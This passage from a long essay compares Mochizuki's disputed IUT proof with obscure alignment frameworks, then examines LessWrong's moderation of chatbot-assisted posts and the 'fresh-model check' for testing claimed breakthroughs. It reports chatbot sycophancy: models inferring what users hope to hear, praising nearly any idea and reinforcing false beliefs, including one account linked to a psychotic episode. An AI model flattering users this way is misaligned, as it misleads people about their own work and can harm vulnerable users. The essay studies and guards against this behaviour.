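Mochizuki's own group is also writing Lean code, but he wants it mainly as a way to communicate the logic of IUT, which he considers rather simple. He describes a vicious cycle in which people won't study the papers until they are confident the theory is correct, and can't become confident without studying the papers. Landry's critic, who would not read the work because it was probably crankery, was in the same cycle. A machine-checked record might break it by giving readers confidence before they study the papers.

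In April 2026 Mochizuki reported that his group had code for the last part of the disputed step, though he called it skeletal and not yet ready for release. To write it, the group had split the step in two at an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. They were still working on the part that leads up to this result. Outsiders will need to see the finished code to tell whether it proves the disputed comparison or assumes it.

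Even then, Topaz pointed out, only human mathematicians can judge whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code mean what they should. An author could object that the formal version leaves out something essential, as Mochizuki did with the version by Scholze and Stix. That objection would be easier to test, though, because the two sides could compare individual lines of code.

A correct proof may also need rewriting before other people can use it. In October 2026 the mathematician Yasuyuki Kawahigashi wrote in his seminar news, *河東セミナーニュース* (2026), about a paper from OpenAI that solves a famous problem in operator algebras. A specialist had told him that the paper was correct. The specialist was already writing a shorter version that would be easier to understand, and expected the same idea to solve related problems.

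### Who translated, and whether the author agreed

| Author | Who restated or checked the argument | Time to a verdict | Author's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heegner | Birch, Stark and others | 15 years | Died before the verdict |
| De Branges | Emel'ianov and the Leningrad seminar | A few months | Thanked the seminar and published a similar version |
| Mochizuki | Scholze and Stix, Joshi, the LANA team | Still no consensus in spring 2026 | Rejected the version by Scholze and Stix, and is writing his own in Lean |

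De Branges had the great advantage of meeting in person with people who knew the problem well and wanted to understand his solution. Emel'ianov soon reached a version that his colleagues could check without the original background. Nobody has yet done this for IUT, although the LANA team has had Hoshi's help for longer than the Leningrad seminar had de Branges's. Either the argument has a gap or it is unusually hard to separate from its vocabulary.

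Of the three cases, only Mochizuki's is a test of what a private vocabulary does. Heegner drew on an old textbook, and de Branges used a branch of mathematics that was standard among other specialists. Their vindication is therefore not evidence that frameworks in private terms tend to be sound.

### How far the comparison carries over to alignment

All three men claimed to prove something that other people could already state. A mathematician who understands nothing of IUT still knows what it would mean for the abc conjecture to be true. Alignment frameworks often use private terms in their conclusions as well as in their arguments. A reader told that coherent systems stay safe doesn't know what has supposedly been shown until somebody explains which systems count as coherent.

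Alignment arguments also have premises about the physical world. Once somebody had stated Petillo's nine steps precisely, Lean could be used to confirm that they lead to his conclusion, but not to determine whether self-sustaining machines would outcompete living things. Researchers cannot wait for the kind of independent confirmation that vindicated Heegner's proof, because the most direct way to test Landry's conclusion would be to build the system he warns against.

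Famous problems also attract readers. Mochizuki has had workshops, a visit from a Fields medallist and an international team because a proof of the abc conjecture would matter to so many number theorists. Most solo alignment researchers can expect far less help putting their ideas into familiar terms, however good those ideas are.

People remember Heegner and de Branges because they turned out to be right. Suppose that 1,000 people publish obscure proofs of famous conjectures and five of the proofs are correct. If historians write about all five but only ten of the failures, a third of the proofs readers hear about will be correct, although only one in 200 of the published proofs is.

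## Screening records and frameworks written with chatbots

Few authors get readers like Mochizuki's. A first post on LessWrong goes to a moderator, who may have about a minute to decide whether to publish it. The forum lists the posts it rejects, usually with reasons, so outsiders can see how it treats frameworks from unknown authors. Since 2025 many of these authors have worked with a chatbot, which has changed what they submit and how moderators screen it.

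### What the moderators ask for

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. In 2023 a surge of interest in AI brought many more new users. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that the moderators could approve weak posts and let users vote them down, which wasted many people's time, or block them privately, which meant nobody could catch a mistake. They decided to block weak posts but list them on a public page, and invited anyone to search it for good work they had wrongly rejected.

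A moderator also drafted advice for newcomers, which was that a first post should make clear in about three sentences whom it is for and what its core point is, with the strongest piece of evidence if possible. The moderator compared a first post to an admissions essay and warned that long manifestos were more likely to fail. The moderator also advised newcomers to write a few short posts and build some credibility before asking anyone to evaluate a long treatise.

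Three sentences leave no room to define ten private terms, so the author has to state the claim without them. The researcher behind the invented framework could replace "coherent systems have stable anchors" with the claim that a system whose choices change in fewer than 5% of test situations over a year will keep accepting correction. That claim may well be false, but a moderator can see at once what it means and what evidence it would need.

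Several of the standard reasons for rejection concern language. One is that the post was hard to assess because it was long and its opening did not explain its goal. In another, the moderators cite "use of weird categories" as a sign of muddled reasoning, and in a third they recommend defining things clearly or "tabooing" them, as Yudkowsky proposed. In a draft FAQ, the moderators said that established users might be read more charitably than new ones. A newcomer may therefore have a post rejected for prose that readers would tolerate from Wentworth. This is unequal treatment, but it follows from the rule about reading effort, because an author's good record makes an obscure text more likely to be worth reading.

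One critic replied that LessWrong's members were in no position to complain about outsiders. The critic argued that universities ignore many members for lacking degrees and publications, and that members routinely reinvent existing concepts and spread their own core ideas over many scattered posts. Explaining the basics to newcomers, the critic added, could also help members find mistakes in their own ideas. A moderator answered that a large community can explain itself to a few newcomers, but not to dozens who arrive every day with a proposal they thought of two weeks earlier.

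The moderators instead suggested that the author do more of the work: about 16 hours of background reading, four hours of thought about one narrow question, and then a post. Someone who has spent 60 hours on a framework would have to set most of it aside and present one piece.

### How many posts arrive

In July 2025, the moderator Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform*, a series of short notes, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table then showed an average of about eight a day over the previous month, up from less than one a day earlier and still rising. The table left out comments, which added about 80 more that month.

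Raemon was surprised that the figure was only eight, because the team had about 30 new users to review each morning, and sometimes 60 when there was a backlog. Raemon thought the team rejected more than half of these users, and probably more than three quarters, for submitting chatbot output. That larger group included people who had written about other things, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

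LessWrong probably receives more than its share of this material. When a reader asked several chatbots where to post it, they all suggested LessWrong. Other communities had similar visitors. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, moderators of a pro-AI subreddit had been banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery or created a god.

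About eight months later, Raemon reported that LessWrong was getting far fewer of these posts, without giving a new count. More authors were now sending write-ups of machine learning experiments, such as disabling parts of a language model or altering its residual stream, the running record that each layer reads from and adds to. Many said they were not experts but had made a good-faith effort to check the work. The posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

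Chatbots complicate the case for standard terms. A chatbot can translate a private framework into terms with settled meanings, such as "residual stream", without supplying the reasons missing from the argument. Readers can therefore no longer take familiar terms as a sign that the author knows the field.

In early 2026, a moderator linked to 12 posts the forum had received in the previous 12 hours that the moderator considered obviously written by AI. The team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting such posts, which at a dozen a day is 25 to 75 seconds each. Learning 12 frameworks that each take 60 hours to learn would take 720 hours, so keeping up with a dozen new ones every day would require 90 people working eight-hour days.

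### The "sycophancy trap" notice

The moderators have a standard notice for authors who seem to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap" (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots). In it, they say that since early 2025 they have seen a wave of users who overrate their own work because a chatbot responds with endless patience and enthusiasm to whatever interests them. They apologise for not replying individually, and recommend talking to real people about the ideas and starting again on a different topic with much smaller, more specific questions.

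Another notice covers work that relies heavily on a chatbot. One of its examples is "posts introducing some new concept and terminology that explains how LLMs work", which it says are generally less novel or interesting than they may seem.

These notices take seconds to send, and they may be right about nearly everyone who gets them. But they describe how the author probably came to write the post rather than identifying a gap in it. Someone whose framework is circular can dismiss the notice as prejudice, and someone with one faulty step in an otherwise good argument doesn't learn which step it is. A single question such as "What would I observe if the anchor were unstable?" would help either of them more, but a moderator with a minute per post doesn't have time to ask it and judge the answer.

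### A reader who always understands

Justis Mills wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) for people who believed that their chatbot had become conscious or that they had discovered a new framework for AI alignment with its help. Raemon had asked for an article that moderators could send to such people.

Mills explained the chatbot's behaviour by how companies build it. They first train a model to predict text, which makes it very good at picking up small clues about the writer. They then adjust it using people's ratings of its replies, which favours replies that users like. The system can therefore infer what a user hopes to hear, and it tends to say it. If she presents herself as a serious researcher working on a fundamental problem, it responds like her assistant in a film about her great success. Mills doubted that this involved any deception and thought the model was just matching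 her tone.

Suppose the researcher who wrote the three circular definitions pastes them into a chatbot and asks what happens to an anchor when drift increases. It answers that the anchor becomes less stable and the system loses coherence. This is correct by her definitions, but it contains no information about any AI system, because the chatbot needs only those three lines to produce it. After fifty such exchanges in which the chatbot never misuses her vocabulary, it is natural for her to feel understood.

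Unlike the listeners in the experiments on odd figures, a chatbot that accepts every phrase doesn't help settle what the phrase means, and it can build on the vague version. She might ask for a mathematical version and get a page of symbols in which nobody can compute *D*. The framework would then be longer and look more rigorous, but no independent reader would have checked it.

Mills found that a chatbot would call almost any idea "good" if its coherence was above about three out of ten. Asking for brutal honesty didn't help much, because the chatbot then criticised everything. A useful critic has to respond differently to good and bad ideas, and he thought chatbots were poorly suited to that and would become unreliable where the work became original. He was writing in July 2025, and newer models may be better at this.

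His evidence was testimony and an account of how companies train their models. One person he quoted had considered, as a sort of hypothetical, whether a chatbot was conscious, and had a psychotic episode within about a week. In hindsight, this person saw that they had asked leading questions and received leading answers. Such accounts show that a chatbot can reinforce a false belief, but not how often this happens or how much a long conversation adds to the effect.

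An experimenter could measure that effect using ten sound frameworks and ten with a necessary premise removed. The chatbot would rate each one at the start of a conversation and again after fifty friendly turns that contain no new argument. If the average rating rises from 6 to 9 for the sound frameworks and from 4 to 7 for the broken ones, the chatbot has become more flattering. The two-point gap remains, though, so a reader who allows for the inflation can still learn something from the ratings. If both groups end at 9, the final ratings no longer help a reader tell sound frameworks from broken ones.

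Chatbots are also good at some things a solo researcher badly needs. Mills called them an amazing help with factual questions. An author can ask a chatbot which existing work is closest to hers and what other people call the idea, then check the answer by opening the papers it names. The researcher for whom the forum found no reviewer could have started by doing this.

### The fresh-model check

eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, proposed a way for authors to test such work before showing it to anyone. The post begins with some warning signs. The author has never published peer-reviewed research in the area, and a chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory switched on. The work often combines several fields, contains new terminology, and uses words such as "recursive", "emergent"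 and "coherence". None of these signs shows that an idea is wrong, and serious researchers use all three words, but together they are a good reason to run the check.

The author first opens a leading model she has never discussed the project with, with memory and personalisation turned off and preferably from a new account. She decides how much weight to give the answer before seeing it, then attaches a document with the main claims and evidence.

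In the request, the user calls the work "the attached project" without saying whose it is, because models tend to offer validation when users present work as their own. The user asks for a 200-word summary, then for a judgement on whether the project is scientifically valid, whether it is new and whether its mathematics is correct. The user also mentions that some people do interesting research with chatbots while others only believe they do, and asks which this is. The model must consider several hypotheses throughout and give a probability for each.

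For a framework in private terms, the summary may be the most informative part. Suppose the author runs the request in three separate conversations. If one summary treats an "anchor" as a goal, another as a set of training examples and the third as a fixed rule, her text doesn't make clear what an anchor is. If all three only repeat her definitions, she can ask for a version without her terms. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence that her text is clear, since the models may infer the same meaning from the word's ordinary use.

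If the answer is critical, she will be tempted to take it back to the original chatbot, which may well persuade her that the criticism is mistaken. eggsyntax advises against this and suggests asking the new model how to fix the problems it found. But the new model can also start agreeing with her once her messages show what answer she wants.

If the work survives, she needs a specific, quantitative hypothesis, ideally no longer than a couple of sentences, and an experiment that could show it to be false. She should publicly register her prediction and planned analysis before she runs the experiment. For the invented framework, she might predict that systems with less than 5% drift in their first six months will resist correction in fewer than ten of 1,000 new situations. If they resist in 200, she will know the prediction was wrong, which she could not have learned by discussing anchors.

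She turns to human readers only after that. She writes the shortest and simplest version she can, links to the model's evaluation so that others can repeat it, and adds the data and one sentence on why the result matters. If nobody responds, she makes it shorter and clearer and tries again.

### How much a model's approval is worth

eggsyntax gave no figures for how often the fresh model's verdict is right. Suppose, for illustration, that it approves 80% of valuable frameworks and 10% of worthless ones, and that one framework in 200 is valuable. Of 1,000 frameworks, it approves four of the five valuable ones and about 100 of the 995 worthless ones. A framework with its approval then has about a 4% chance of being valuable, compared with 0.5% before. By the earlier arithmetic, that would justify reading a six-hour version but not a 60-hour one.

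This assumes that the author asks only once. If she asks ten times and the answers are independent, a worthless framework has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one approval, and a reader who sees only the favourable answer can't tell how many times she asked. The check invites readers to repeat the evaluation, which is a good safeguard.

A reviewer can estimate the model's error rates by testing it. She could check whether it detects gaps by removing a necessary premise from a published argument and submitting both versions. She could check whether it is biased against unfamiliar words by taking a correct result, such as the theorem on natural latents, replacing its terms with invented ones defined just as clearly, and seeing whether the verdict changes. A model that rejects the renamed theorem would also reject a sound framework because of its vocabulary.

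Some evidence suggests that models can cope with unfamiliar subjects. In reply to a sceptic, eggsyntax described leading a team whose experiments showed that current models could propose and test hypotheses in toy scientific domains invented for the purpose. However, results in a toy domain can prove a hypothesis wrong. When a framework's definitions are circular, a model has to notice that no result could do so.

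The author also has to read the model's answer critically, which people seem to find difficult. On LessWrong in early 2026, a commenter posted a version of his argument written by Claude Opus 4.6 and said it was what he should have written himself. Other readers found it almost empty. He reread it, agreed, and explained that such text is "good enough at first glance" that people forget to examine it as they would their own. This is only one case, and it concerns prose, but an author may be just as slow to notice that a fluent review of her framework doesn't mention the framework's central gap.

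### Charlie Steiner's objection

Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong commenter, objected to the claim that an idea needs a hypothesis, an experiment and a registered prediction to count as science. Scientists also build equipment, make observations without a hypothesis and fit formulas to existing data. A theory can be valuable because it makes the same predictions as the current one more simply, or because it identifies the right causes without numbers. Someone can also propose an experiment and leave others to run it. Steiner worried that readers who believed in their own breakthroughs would feel that the standard existed only to shut them out.

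Steiner accepted that the steps were a great way for an unknown author to convince sceptics, because they leave sceptics little work to do. But in science, people mostly make the next person's part easier. Steiner therefore proposed two broader demands. The author should know the state of the art in the field, or be close to learning any part they don't know, and should have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

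eggsyntax agreed with most of this, and explained that the post had to be short enough for the people who needed it to read it. In the cases eggsyntax had read, the problem was often that the ideas were "fuzzy descriptive claims that use terms in imprecise ways" and could not say anything concrete about the world. If the post admitted that science doesn't always need a testable hypothesis, readers who had been fooled would decide that theirs was one of the exceptions. eggsyntax asked for suggestions on how to avoid discouraging valid work without giving those readers an easy way out.

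Both have a point, because a rule for a first check can be stricter than a definition of science. But Steiner's version is more useful for alignment theory, because an author who writes about machines that don't exist yet, as Landry does, often can't run the decisive experiment. The fresh-model check already exempts pure mathematics from the experimental step, and infra-Bayesianism would mostly be exempt too. Steiner's demand still applies to such work, and an author can partly meet it with one case in which her idea and the nearest existing one give different answers.

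A later commenter defended theories that explain what people have already observed. The commenter's examples were Darwin, whose theory explained a great deal about nature at once, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who filled thousands of notebook pages developing his ideas about machines through observation and reasoning. The commenter conceded that both were outliers and that any particular person is unlikely to match them.

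### Rules about wording

LessWrong's moderators have increasingly relied on rules about how authors produce their text. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI text in their submissions. The forum's 2026 update, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to put a model's output in labelled blocks, including text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. Software rejects posts that score above a threshold for unlabelled AI text, and the moderators lowered this threshold and extended the system to established users. New users whose submissions are mostly labelled AI text are still unlikely to get approval.

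A reason given in the policy applies equally to private terms. Readers take a sentence as evidence of what its author believes, and may ask why she is so confident in it. If she has to answer that the chatbot wrote it and she isn't so sure, the sentence has misled them. A definition of "anchor" that she can't explain without the chatbot misleads them in the same way.

However, the rule covers only the wording, so an author may use facts, arguments and examples that she developed with a model if she writes them up herself. She could develop a circular framework over months of chatbot conversations, describe it in her own prose and pass the filter. Rewriting might help, because she may discover that she can't explain a step. But if she coined the private terms herself, she could repeat them just as easily.

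The filter can also miss text that the written rule appears to cover. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, dictates rough drafts, has a model turn them into prose in his style and then edits the result. He pointed out that the policy seemed to require him to label several popular posts as AI output. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that their detector had scored them all at zero. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, said he had been surprised by how badly people, including some experienced users, judge whether that is true.

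The Effective Altruism Forum had similar trouble when it asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some who had used it only for research disclosed it needlessly, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely changed. In July 2026 the forum began labeling posts automatically with a detector its moderators had found remarkably accurate.

Newcomers worry about mistakes in the other direction. One wrote that two commercial detectors had rated three of his papers 55% to 70% likely to be AI-generated, although he had used no AI. He suspected that the detectors were reacting to structured, impersonal prose, which many careful authors write. *A Constructive Newcomer's Reflection on LessWrong's AI-Writing Policy* suggests that authors should document which tools they used and what they contributed themselves. Such a record could help an honest author, but a moderator would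 have to read it and decide whether to believe it.

Authors who write poorly in English have a harder choice about whether to use a chatbot. Mills thought AI-savvy readers were more likely to stop reading a chatbot's polished prose than broken English, and advised authors to write the simplest version themselves, in a few sentences. That is good advice for getting past a filter, but authors who follow it lose a tool that could have made a longer argument easier to understand.

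### Good work among the rejected posts

The commenter who defended Darwin and Ashby found the warning signs in 2025, while deeply involved in a project that closely matched them. They felt crushed and humiliated, then half-convinced themselves that the list didn't apply because the chatbot had only helped to organise their reasoning. They kept working with a constant sense of dread. The experts they wrote to never replied, probably because they were getting many similar messages. The commenter was unwilling to post the ideas publicly in case the ideas were good, and eventually decided to prepare a paper for peer review, where someone would be obliged to evaluate it in good faith.

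We can't tell from this account whether the idea is any good. The author could learn little from silence either, since experts who can't keep up with their mail will ignore sound and unsound ideas alike. Peer review is a sensible next step, although an editor can reject the paper without sending it to a reviewer. The author's secrecy also made it harder to find a reader, and sharing a half-page summary of one claim would have risked very little.

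In *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer whose post LessWrong had rejected asks how many other people the forum had turned down in the same way. The newcomer wanted an explanation they could understand, even if it was that the idea was crazy. One reader looked up the rejected post and found it scattered, which is feedback most rejected authors don't get.

Nobody knows how often the moderators reject good work. Anyone can read the public list of rejected posts, but finding one that was wrongly rejected takes the careful reading that the moderators skim to avoid. One reader who opened the list when it was new came away with more respect for the moderators. A quick look can confirm that most of the posts are bad, but a valuable framework written in private terms would look much like the rest.

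A low share of mistaken rejections can also be misleading. Suppose 3,000 new users each submit a framework in a year, and 15 of the frameworks are valuable. If moderators reject 2,900, including 12 of the valuable ones, they have turned away 80% of the valuable work. But only 0.4% of their rejections are mistakes, so someone who checked 100 of them at random would probably find none.

Measuring that second figure requires posts whose quality is already known. With the moderators' consent, an experimenter could collect 40 alignment results that specialists consider sound but that the moderators have not seen. Volunteers would rewrite 20 of them in invented terms, and the experimenter would submit all 40 to the ordinary queue from new accounts. If the moderators rejected 15 of the rewritten posts and five of the others, the unfamiliar vocabulary would account for ten extra rejections among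 the 20 rewritten posts. The experimenter could then run the same 40 posts through the fresh-model check to see whether it would have saved any of the rejected ones.
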